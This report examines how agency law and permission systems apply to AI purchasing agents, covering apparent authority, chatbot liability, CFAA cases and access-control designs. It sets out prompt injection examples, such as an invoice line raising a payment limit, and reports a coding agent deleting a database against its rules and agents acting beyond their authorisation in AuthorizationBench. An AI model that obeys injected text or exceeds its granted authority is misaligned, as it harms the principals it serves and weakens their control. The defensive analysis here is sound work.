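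Agency law deals with the ambiguity Hohfeld saw in the word "authority" by dividing authority into two kinds. *Actual authority* depends on what the principal communicated to the agent, while *apparent authority* depends on what the principal led an outsider to believe.

### Actual authority

Under the Restatement, agents have actual authority to do something if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to do it. The authority is *express* if the principal put it into words, as in a matrix that lets a buyer spend up to £5,000. It is *implied* if it follows from the job or from earlier dealings. For example, a buyer who may order shelving may also agree a delivery date, even if nobody mentioned one.

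Implied authority can grow without anyone deciding to extend it. In *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead* (1968), a chairman had for some time made large deals on his own and told his board afterwards. The Court of Appeal held that he had actual authority to make them because the board had accepted this practice. Similarly, a manager who silently accepts ten £8,000 orders from a buyer with a £5,000 limit risks giving the buyer authority to exceed that limit.

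Actual authority also depends on the agent's honesty. In 2013 the High Court considered finance agreements that a Mr Bassini had made for Watford football club, which he owned and in practice ran. The court found that he had authority, but added that directors have no authority to act in a way they do not honestly think is in the company's interest (Walker Morris, *Directors' actual and apparent authority to bind company*, 2014). By the same reasoning, a buyer who orders £3,000 worth of chairs for their own home has no actual authority to do so, even though the sum is within the limit.

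### Apparent authority

The leading English case is *Freeman and Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964). Two men, Kapoor and Hoon, had set up a company to buy and resell an estate. The board had the power to appoint a managing director but never did. Kapoor ran the business anyway, with the other directors' knowledge, and hired a firm of architects. When the architects asked for their fees of about £291, the company replied that Kapoor had no authority to hire them. The Court of Appeal ordered the company to pay.

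Lord Justice Diplock explained that apparent authority is a relationship between the principal and the outsider, and that the agent need not even know about it. He required four things of an outsider who wanted to enforce a contract against a company on this basis:

- Somebody had represented to the outsider that the agent had authority to make this kind of contract.
- The person who did so had actual authority to manage the company's business, or the relevant part of it.
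- The representation led the outsider to make the contract.
- Nothing in the company's constitution took away its capacity to make the contract or to delegate the authority to the agent.

A representation can consist of conduct, as when Kapoor's fellow directors let him act as managing director. The second condition prevents agents from giving themselves apparent authority, so a buyer who merely tells a supplier "my limit is £50,000" does not acquire apparent authority to spend that much.

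Suppose the company employs a human buyer with the same £5,000 limit as its AI agent. It has given the buyer a job title, an e-mail address and order forms, has always paid for what the buyer ordered, and has never told suppliers about the limit. The buyer orders £12,000 worth of shelving. If buyers in similar firms commonly place orders of that size, the supplier can reasonably believe this one may do so too. That belief comes from what the company did, so the company has to pay. Lord Denning gave almost this example in *Hely-Hutchinson*. A board tells its managing director not to order goods worth more than £500 without its approval, but the limit does not affect a supplier who does not know about it.

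If the shelving is useful and fairly priced, the company loses little. If the company can resell it for only £7,000, it loses £5,000. It can claim that sum from the buyer, who had a duty to stay within the limit, but the buyer may not have the money. With different facts, the loss falls elsewhere:

| What happened before the £12,000 order | Does it bind the company? | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
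| The company gave the buyer the job and kept the limit private | Yes | The company, with a claim against the buyer |
| The company had told the supplier about the £5,000 limit | No | The supplier, who knew |
| A warehouse worker falsely claimed to be the buyer | No | The supplier, with a claim against the worker |

The rule in the first row seems fair, because the company could have prevented the loss with one letter to its suppliers, while a supplier cannot see the company's matrix. The US federal government is an exception, so its contractors need to see an officer's warrant.

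English judges have disagreed about how readily a supplier must suspect that an agent lacks authority. In the Watford case, the court would have protected the lender unless its belief in Bassini's authority was dishonest or irrational. In 2019 the Privy Council, whose judges mostly also sit on the UK Supreme Court, preferred a stricter test in *East Asia Company v PT Satria Tirtatama Energindo*, under which an outsider cannot rely on apparent authority if it ignores facts that would have led a reasonable person to ask questions. So if a customer's buyer wants the shelving sent to a private house, the supplier should call the company.

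### Ratification

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards. In agency law, this is called *ratification*, and it gives the act the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority. It needs no form or signature. A company that learns what the buyer ordered and at what price, and then puts up the shelves, has probably ratified the order by its conduct. By contrast, a US government agency can ratify an official's unauthorised commitment only if the case meets a list of written conditions.

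Under the Restatement, a principal cannot ratify only the good parts of a deal or ratify after the supplier has withdrawn, and is not bound by a ratification made without knowing important facts. English law is harder on suppliers who try to withdraw. In *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), the Court of Appeal let a company ratify its agent's acceptance of an offer after the other side had tried to withdraw the offer.

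### Section 40 and limits on directors

Some limits apply to the directors themselves. Suppose the company's articles forbid the board to spend more than £100,000 without a shareholder vote, and the board signs a £150,000 contract without one. Section 40 of the *Companies Act 2006* treats the directors' power to bind the company, or to authorise others to do so, as free of that restriction if the other party acted in good faith. The other party need not ask about restrictions, and a court presumes good faith unless somebody proves otherwise. Knowing that the directors are exceeding their powers is not by itself bad faith.

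The High Court applied the section in *Jusan Technologies v Uconinvest* (2025). Jusan's directors had registered Uconinvest as a shareholder although a document required by the company's rules had never taken effect. According to Teacher Stern's *Have Faith! A High Court Ruling On Directors' Authority* (2025), the court agreed with Jusan that the directors had exceeded their powers but upheld the registration because nobody disputed Uconinvest's good faith.

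Insiders get less protection. If the other party is one of the company's directors, or someone connected with one, the company can usually cancel the transaction. That director, and any director who authorised it, must hand over any gain and compensate the company for any loss.

Section 40 covers limits in the constitution, shareholders' resolutions and shareholders' agreements. The buyer's £5,000 limit comes from a matrix that managers wrote, so section 40 does not cover it. A supplier who wants to enforce the £12,000 order must therefore also show that the buyer had apparent authority.

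### Orders placed by software

An AI agent cannot be an agent in the legal sense. A comment in the Restatement describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in ways the user did not foresee. On this view, a company whose AI agent exceeds its authority has used a tool rather than appointed a representative who disobeyed.

The United States had legislation on contracts made by software long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) dates from 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it. Section 14 provides that a program can form a contract with a person, or with another program even if no individual knew about or reviewed what the programs did. So a company cannot get out of an order just because no employee saw it.

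The section leaves the terms of the contract to other law, so it does not settle what happens to a private limit. A different section lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a company's program, such as a typing error the program gave them no chance to correct. A company whose own program makes the mistake has no matching right and must rely on the general law of mistake.

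The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for a chatbot is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the airline issuing his ticket. The reply linked to another page on the site that ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused his claim.

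Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information, not an unauthorised contract. But its reasoning suggests that a company may face more legal risk from software than from an employee. Employees cannot create apparent authority by exaggerating what they are allowed to do, because the claim has to come from the principal. If an AI agent writes to a supplier that it can approve orders of up to £50,000, no separate person made the claim, so a court might treat it as the company's own statement.

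A supplier still cannot knowingly take advantage of an obvious mistake, but that knowledge can be hard to prove when both sides use software. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* in 2020. A fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the court held that this broke its contract with B2C2, the trader that had profited. Since no human at B2C2 had known of the trades when they happened, the majority looked at what its programmer had known when he wrote the program, and found no intention to exploit a mistake.

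The company with the purchasing agent can easily protect itself by printing on every order that orders above £5,000 are valid only with the purchasing manager's written confirmation. A supplier who then receives a £12,000 order without that confirmation can hardly claim to have thought the company had agreed to it.

### The "rogue agent" defence

At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejected the idea that a company should not answer for an AI agent that disobeyed its instructions. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Ferguson objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson claimed that when companies had said a system slipped out of human control, the records later showed that it had done what someone told it to do.

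PocketOS had given its coding agent explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them when it deleted the database. But as Brinsa points out, the agent did not exceed the access it had. Somebody had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and a company can be responsible for leaving it there even if it never ordered the deletion.

Ferguson's remarks are not law, and he has taken a narrower view of liability for companies that supply AI. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He thought a supplier should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the product unlawfully.

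California has gone further with a statute, AB 316, in force since January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that they did not cause it.

### Permission from the user and from the website

So far the supplier has wanted the order to stand, but a website may object to dealing with an AI agent at all, even one its customer has authorised. In the United States, such disputes often involve the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law that covers people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed their authorised access.

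The Supreme Court interpreted the phrase "exceeds authorized access" in *Van Buren v United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money, which his department's rules forbade. The court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded authorised access, because his login entitled him to retrieve such records. His reason for retrieving them did not matter.

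Justice Thomas pointed out in dissent that a valet who may park a car may not take it for a joyride, which is how most employers think of permission. But the majority feared that the government's reading would make criminals of employees who sent personal e-mails from a work computer against company policy. The ruling therefore distinguishes a breach of permission from the crime of hacking, and an employer can still dismiss someone like Van Buren. The court left open whether only technical barriers limit access under the statute, or whether contracts and policies can too.

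An earlier case gave websites more power over other companies' access. In *Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords with that company (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)).

Amazon relied on the same law against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025. On 9 March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from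 the site, reasoning that a customer's permission could not replace Amazon's.

The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains how the technical details decided the case. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

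On this reasoning, the court did not have to decide whose permission counts, because a company that does not access a computer needs no authorisation. The result also depends on how the software is built. If an agent did the same shopping with the same customer's consent, but ran on its developer's servers and contacted Amazon directly, the developer might be liable. The court expressly left that possibility open, along with claims in contract and tort.

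On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity's assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case is now back in the district court. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling concerned only a temporary order, so new evidence about how the assistant works could still change the outcome.

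Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its store that month. The message customers saw referred to Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords.

Contract law may shift the risk to customers. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, worries that people could accidentally incur serious liability if every site set its own rules, but accepts that site operators need some power to keep hostile visitors out. A company with a purchasing agent should check each approved supplier's terms before letting the agent log in, because a supplier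 could close the account even if the agent stayed within every limit in the company's matrix.

### Is agency law the right model?

Even if AI agents are tools in law, the rules for human agents might be a useful guide to governing them. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses concepts from agency law without assuming that its rules apply directly. Kolt identifies three problems that human and AI agents share. Agents know things their principals do not, the extent of their authority may be unclear, and they may fail to act in the principal's interest. An instruction to "keep the office stocked", for example, leaves much unspecified, whether a person or a program receives it.

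Kolt (2026, Notre Dame Law Review) argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail for software agents that make, at great speed and scale, decisions nobody can interpret. Kolt wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible to others and clarify who is liable for them.

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, also notes that parties other than the user, such as the company that supplies the agent, can influence what it does, a difficulty that rarely arises with human employees. A supplier might steer its purchasing agents towards sellers that pay it a commission. Lee thinks current agency law cannot deal with these "shadow principals" but would adapt the law rather than abandon it.

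Others would start with the organisations involved. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that making AI agents legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient. The law has long treated corporations, Hindu idols and rivers as persons, but they have always acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned and replaced. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. On this view, a company should name someone to answer for its AI purchasing agent, much as a British government department has an accounting officer.

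Product liability would put more of the cost on developers. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, has argued for applying it to AI, partly because it gives the firms that know most about a system's risks a reason to reduce them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim under it, for injury and for certain damage to property or data. A company whose agent overspent by £7,000 would have to rely on its contract with the developer instead.

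These approaches address different questions, so they compete less than they seem to. A supplier with an unpaid £12,000 invoice needs to know whether the order binds the company, which product liability law doesn't settle. Agency law has a well-tested rule for orders placed by human buyers, and courts could apply it to software by asking what the supplier reasonably believed. Whether the company can then recover its loss from the developer depends on what went wrong. The developer may deserve part of the blame if the agent ignored a clear limit, but the company should bear the loss itself if nobody there told the agent about the limit.

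## Writing permissions for an AI agent

A company has several ways to tell its AI agent what it may do. It can put a sentence in the *prompt*, the text that tells the model what to do. It can choose which tools the agent gets, attach an *access scope* to the agent's credential, or write a rule about the details of each tool call. Here is the purchasing agent's permission in all four forms:

| Form | The agent's permission | What it leaves open |
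|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the prompt | "Pay invoices from approved suppliers, up to £5,000 each and £20,000 a day." | Whether the model understands the sentence and obeys it |
| List of tools | read_invoice, place_order, pay_invoice | Whom the agent pays, how much and how often |
| Access scope | invoices.read, orders.write, payments.write | The same, even if the agent reaches the payment system without its usual tools |
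| Rule over a tool's arguments | Allow pay_invoice if the amount is at most £5,000 and the bank account is on the approved list | The daily total, and whether the goods arrived |

The sentence is the only form that expresses both limits, but it relies entirely on the model to follow it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a user who writes "summarize and send the report" has stated a goal, and a computer cannot check an action against a goal. A checkable grant would have to specify the permitted operations, objects and recipients, the time allowed, and how far the agent may pass on its authority. Other text the model reads can also affect whether it follows the sentence. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in that text, such as a line in an invoice claiming that the supplier's limit is now £15,000.

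A list of tools sets firm but crude limits on an agent. An agent with no tool for adding suppliers cannot add one that way, even if an invoice contains instructions to do so. The limits are crude because a tool that can pay £50 can usually pay £50,000 as well.

Scopes come from OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give one application limited access to their account with another. The service that receives the request checks the scope, so the limit holds even if the agent bypasses its tools. But scopes usually describe only a type of operation. A scope such as files.read doesn't specify which documents the task needs, who may receive them or when the task ends. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to transfer a quarter of their Citi balance to Chase. The amount depends on the balance at the time, so no fixed scope can express it, and the customer has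 to authorise transfers in general.

### Matching scopes to the task

The server that issues credentials normally receives an agent's request but not its task. If an agent needs only to list a company's search services but also asks for access to the company's list of subscriptions, the server will grant both, provided the agent is eligible for them. One remedy is to have a second model compare the scopes an agent requests with the task it received.

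In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues at Cisco (2025) propose sending the user's original words to the server through a trusted intermediary. A language model on the server then decides whether each requested tool suits the task. To test this, they generated tasks that needed one, two or three tools, and mixed the right tools with wrong ones. Most of the wrong tools came from the same software as the right ones, which made them harder to reject.

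As the judge, GPT-4o decided correctly 96% of the time for tasks that needed one tool, 86% for two and 72% for three. Most of the decline came from GPT-4o refusing tools the agent needed. For three-tool tasks, it approved only 57% of the necessary tools. If those decisions were independent, an agent would receive all three tools only about 19% of the time (0.57³). GPT-4o did better on a public dataset whose tasks read more like lists of steps, where it decided correctly 82% of the time for three-tool tasks.

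GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one would probably do better, but the method would still be limited to the scopes that exist. When the task is to buy printer paper, it could deny the purchasing agent permission to edit the supplier list, but it could not limit the payment to £5,000 if the bank offers only payments.write.

### Rules over arguments

A tool call consists of the tool's name and its *arguments*, the details that the agent fills in, such as an amount and an account number. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks both. The purchasing agent's permission could consist of two rules:

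- Allow pay_invoice when the amount is at most £5,000 and the account is on the approved list.
- Forbid pay_invoice when the amount is above £5,000, and ask the user what to do.

Progent applies the "forbid" rules first, then looks for an "allow" rule that fits, and blocks any call that no rule covers. After blocking a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or send the agent an explanation so that the agent can try something else. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

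Writing such rules by hand for every task would be tedious, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. This creates a new risk, because a prompt injection could persuade the model to loosen the rules. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with a *solver*, a program that can prove whether one set of conditions is contained in another. If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only when

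A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an e-mail from Alice. The initial rules let the agent only find that e-mail. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs an expansion that lets it read messages and post to Slack. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the rules narrow automatically so that it can post only to that user. Following a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger would require another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

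On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks that includes banking and e-mail, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on ordinary work. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the model that wrote the rules. Claude Sonnet 4 was much harder to attack even without Progent, and Progent cut the share from 6.8% to 0.5%.

The 1.0% came from a setting in which Progent approved every expansion automatically, so it is weak evidence about the value of approval. The initial rules alone reduced the figure to 2.5%, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from giving the agent a short list of permitted calls before it reads anything an attacker could have written. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the revisions were expansions, so the reviewer's workload was modest.

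Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the rules. If a hidden message persuades the purchasing agent to favour one approved supplier over a cheaper one, Progent will still allow every call. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them. If someone types £50,000 instead of £5,000, Progent will enforce the wrong limit.

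The daily limit is awkward too, because a Progent rule checks one call at a time. After the agent has paid out £17,000, the rules could narrow to allow at most £3,000 more, but restoring the £5,000 limit the next morning would count as an expansion. It is simpler for the payment system to keep the running total. Some newer designs keep similar records for agents in general. Bounded Agents, for example, tracks an agent's budget and what it has already done in a session, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026).

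### A profile for each agent

Rules and scopes don't record who decided on £5,000, or why. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes a document to record this, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). The Forum created it because companies can increasingly describe what an agent is able to do, but often have no consistent way to determine what it may do in a particular workflow.

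The Forum defines *autonomy* as the degree to which an agent decides how to pursue an objective, sets its own sub-goals and acts without a person directing it in real time. It defines *authority* as the permissions the agent has received, such as to read, write, communicate or transact. Authority includes making binding commitments only where the company has explicitly granted that permission.

Autonomy and authority can vary separately. A purchasing agent that compares forty suppliers and plans a month of orders by itself has a lot of autonomy, but it has little authority if a person must approve every order. A simple script that pays every invoice it receives has little autonomy but a lot of authority. An agent without the power to make commitments may still have apparent authority.

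The profile has seven sections. A delegated-authority matrix covers only some of the same ground:

| Section of the profile | Contents | Equivalent in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's identity, purpose and boundaries | The post and the type of decision |
| B. Operating context | The workflow, users, systems, kinds of data and countries involved | None, apart from some conditions |
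| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, with a checkpoint and an approver for those with serious effects | Limit, conditions, co-signature and next approver |
| D. Controls and enforcement | How access controls, monitoring and shutdown mechanisms hold the agent to section C | None |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | The tests the agent must pass before release, and before it gets more authority | None |
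| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Performance, incidents and every significant change | None |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Owners, approvals, review dates and events that trigger a new review | Expiry date |

The draft needs approval from the *deployment owner*, who answers for the agent's results in the workflow, and the *risk owner*, who accepts the risk of delegating to it. In the example, these might be the purchasing manager and the finance director. Both sign again before the agent goes live, along with security or compliance staff if the level of risk requires it. A matrix usually needs approval only from whoever delegates the authority.

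Sections D to F have no equivalent in a matrix because companies that use one assume that employees will read it, were checked for competence when they were hired, and won't change overnight. Section D is therefore the most useful addition. It is complete only when every boundary in section C has a technical point of enforcement, so a company cannot finish the form by writing "up to £5,000" and relying on the model to comply.

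The matrix shows how authority fits together better than a profile does, because it puts every post and limit in one table. A profile covers one agent in one workflow, so an agent that works in three workflows needs three profiles. A company with many agents should probably keep both, and have each profile refer to the matrix for its limits so that the two cannot conflict. The Forum based the profile on workshops, meetings and interviews and calls it an early contribution, so companies should treat it as a thoughtful checklist whose effect on accidents nobody has yet measured.

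Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, proposes a similar record called a *delegation contract*, an internal document with no legal force. He argues that good performance should not automatically bring more authority, because AI systems can be good at one task and bad at another that looks almost the same. Success at answering questions about invoices, for example, is weak evidence that an agent can handle a customer who cannot afford to pay. An agent might start by drafting replies for a person to send, and later send routine replies itself. Holmström treats that change as a new decision about authority, which needs its own evidence.

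### Which decisions to delegate

Before writing a permission, a company has to decide whether the agent should have it at all. Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, offer an AI Decision Matrix for this purpose. The researchers, at the MIT Center for Information Systems Research and the University of Münster, drew on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. Their matrix has two axes. *Ambiguity* is low when the data clearly determine the answer, and high when several answers are reasonable. *Risk* depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do and how hard it would be to reverse. Applied to purchasing, the matrix might look like this:

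| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | *Routine*: reorder printer paper. The agent acts and a person watches for patterns. | *Consequential*: pay a supplier whose bank details have changed. People set strict rules and handle exceptions. |
| High ambiguity | *Exploratory*: suggest ways to furnish a meeting room. People work with the agent and choose among its ideas. | *Strategic*: choose a sole supplier for three years. People decide, with the agent's analysis. |

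The main corporate example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than 50 agents in early 2026. It lets agents make the consequential decision to upgrade a customer's plan, but one of its fixed constraints is never to get a customer's price wrong. Every agent has a named business owner.

The two axes improve on a spending limit because a decision that involves little money can still be risky. But people have to place each decision in the matrix, and that placement can change. One NZ's marketing staff began by asking agents for campaign ideas and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish, which moves the work from exploratory to strategic. The matrix classifies decisions but doesn't control access, so an agent that is only meant to suggest furniture can still buy it if somebody has given it a payment credential.

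### Combining permissions

When an employee gives the purchasing agent a task, at least three sets of permissions apply: the user's (U), the agent's (A) and the task's (T). The safest rule is to allow only what all three contain, which mathematicians call their *intersection*:

Allowed = U ∩ A ∩ T

Suppose an office assistant may request stationery and furniture worth up to £800 per order, and an AI agent may spend up to £5,000 with approved suppliers. If the assistant asks the agent to buy a desk for no more than £600, the agent may buy one from an approved supplier within that limit. If no desk is available at that price, the assistant can raise the limit to at most £800.

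If the system checked only the agent's permissions, the assistant could use the agent to buy a £4,000 desk. Computer scientists call a program that someone misuses in this way a *confused deputy*. OpenFGA's *Task based authorization*, a guide to an open-source permissions system, recommends checking separately whether the user has access and whether the task has permission. The World Economic Forum applies the same principle when one agent calls another, so an agent cannot pass on authority it does not hold.

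*Bounded Agents* (2026) sets out the mathematics. A scope has four parts: the resources an agent may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the pairs of actions it may not combine (X). Two scopes combine as follows:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

X lists prohibitions, so the last part is a *union*, which keeps everything in either set. If the finance team forbids an agent from both adding a supplier and paying one, and the IT team forbids it from both reading customer records and e-mailing outsiders, the agent has to obey both rules. Restrictions can accumulate along a chain of agents, but no agent further down can remove one.

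The user's permissions, U, should contain what the user may ask for. Most employees have no access to the company's bank account, so if U contained only the payments they could make themselves, the intersection would be empty and the agent could never buy anything for them.

Software may also combine permissions differently. In Progent, a company's standing rules take priority over the task's rules, and if a standing rule explicitly allows a call, Progent doesn't check the task's rules. A standing rule that allows payments up to £5,000 would therefore override the assistant's £600 limit. The company can avoid this by writing the standing rule to forbid payments above £5,000 instead, so that the task's rules still apply to smaller ones.

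### When the permission is silent

The main objection to all these forms is that nobody can list every action in advance. Just 20 scopes, each granted or withheld, produce more than a million combinations. Blocking every unlisted action, as Progent does, solves only part of the problem, because an agent can use a permitted action in a way nobody considered. Suppose an approved supplier offers 10% off printer paper if the company signs up for a year of monthly deliveries, costing £4,800 in total. The offer is within every limit, but nobody decided whether the agent may make a year-long commitment.

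Economists have studied the same problem in contracts between people, which are always incomplete because the parties cannot foresee everything and writing it all down would be too expensive. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this work to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They describe a robot that is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around the vase, because the worker knows what the employer would want even though the contract doesn't mention vases. Courts and social norms also fill such gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to draw on those shared norms too.

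Shared norms work well for vases, but they help less where people disagree about them, as lawyers did about councils' interest rate swaps. Firms also differ on whether a junior buyer may sign a one-year contract. An agent may face choices that no norm covers yet, such as whether it may start fifty copies of itself to compare prices faster.

A sensible presumption would follow the law on implied authority. An agent should presume that it may take ordinary, easily reversed steps that its task requires, but that it may not gain new access, make a longer commitment or do anything hard to reverse. Companies would then not need to forbid the use of a stray token like the one in the PocketOS case, which few would think to do.

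### What the developers' rules presume

Developers also publish rules for their models, which affect what an agent does when a company's instructions don't cover a situation. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), *operators*, the businesses that build products with Claude, can adjust its behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it within the operator's. An operator cannot give users more trust than it has itself.

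Anthropic compares Claude to a new employee. If an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, Claude should assume there is a legitimate reason, perhaps that customers might take its answer as a forecast of delays. It should give instructions less benefit of the doubt the more harmful they could be, and be more careful with an instruction that loosens its limits than with one that tightens them. It should treat instructions in a document as information, so text in an invoice cannot raise the payment limit for that invoice.

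When instructions don't cover a case, Claude should work out what people probably want without assuming too much, and ask if the request is truly ambiguous. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, summarises this default as acting broadly unless told otherwise. If an operator has set Claude up to provide customer service for a software product and a user asks a general coding question, Claude can typically help. This default is reasonable for answering questions, since an unwanted answer does the operator little harm, but it would be a poor guide to spending the operator's money. Anthropic writes that it will probably provide more detailed guidance for agents.

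OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. One reason, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The revision adds guidance on using context, such as earlier conversations, to understand what people want, and a default of following relevant social norms (Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026)). This default is close to what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recommended. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, written before the revision, expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

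The two companies' rules are therefore similar. Both rank the sources of instructions and ask the model to infer what people intend. Anthropic relies more on comparing the model to an employee, while OpenAI now refers to social norms directly. Neither approach clearly settles whether the agent may accept the year's supply of printer paper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

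Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude might not always behave as the constitution intends. A company should therefore write its own default for unclear cases into the agent's permissions, for example: "If these instructions do not clearly cover a purchase, do not make it. Send it to the purchasing manager." The company will sometimes miss a discount while the manager decides, but it will avoid being committed to a year-long paper contract it did not approve.

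## Whether AI agents stay within written limits

A written default protects the company only if the agent follows it. Researchers measure how often agents do so by giving them a task, leaving a forbidden action technically possible and recording whether they take it.

### How AuthorizationBench works

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, describe a test of this kind called AuthorizationBench. They started from 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its principal's instructions. The cases came from news reports, online forums, research papers, and legal and policy documents. For each one they wrote an *authorisation contract* with three parts:

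- the *instruction* that the principal gives the agent;
- the *completion criteria*, any one of which counts as finishing the task;
- the *out-of-authorisation actions*, which are the out-of-scope actions that the agent took in the original case.

In one case, the principal asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. Reporting the correct fix completes the task, and posting on the forum through the principal's account is out of scope. In one run, the agent posted a reply containing sensitive code and then reported the correct fix, so the run counted as both complete and out of scope. An equivalent task for the purchasing agent would be to find the cheapest approved supplier of toner, where placing an order would be out of scope.

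Zhang and colleagues then used language models to turn the 44 cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting (such as travel, healthcare or finance), the harm the forbidden action would do, or the pressure on the agent to take it. Humans approved each plan to change the setting or the harm. The team sorted the pressures into 14 kinds, 12 of which arise in ordinary work. For example, an old instruction may still be in the agent's memory, the permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or a colleague without authority may say that it would be fine to go ahead. The other two are malicious, such as a forged approval.

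The agents worked with simulated accounts, files and shops. No access control blocked the forbidden action, and every task could be finished without taking that action. An agent could also message its principal. Another language model played the principal and replied only when contacted.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses. They ran each of the 24 configurations once on every task, for a total of 6,864 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the results. A person labelled 100 of the runs without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it on completion in all 100 and on scope in 97.

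### About one run in five

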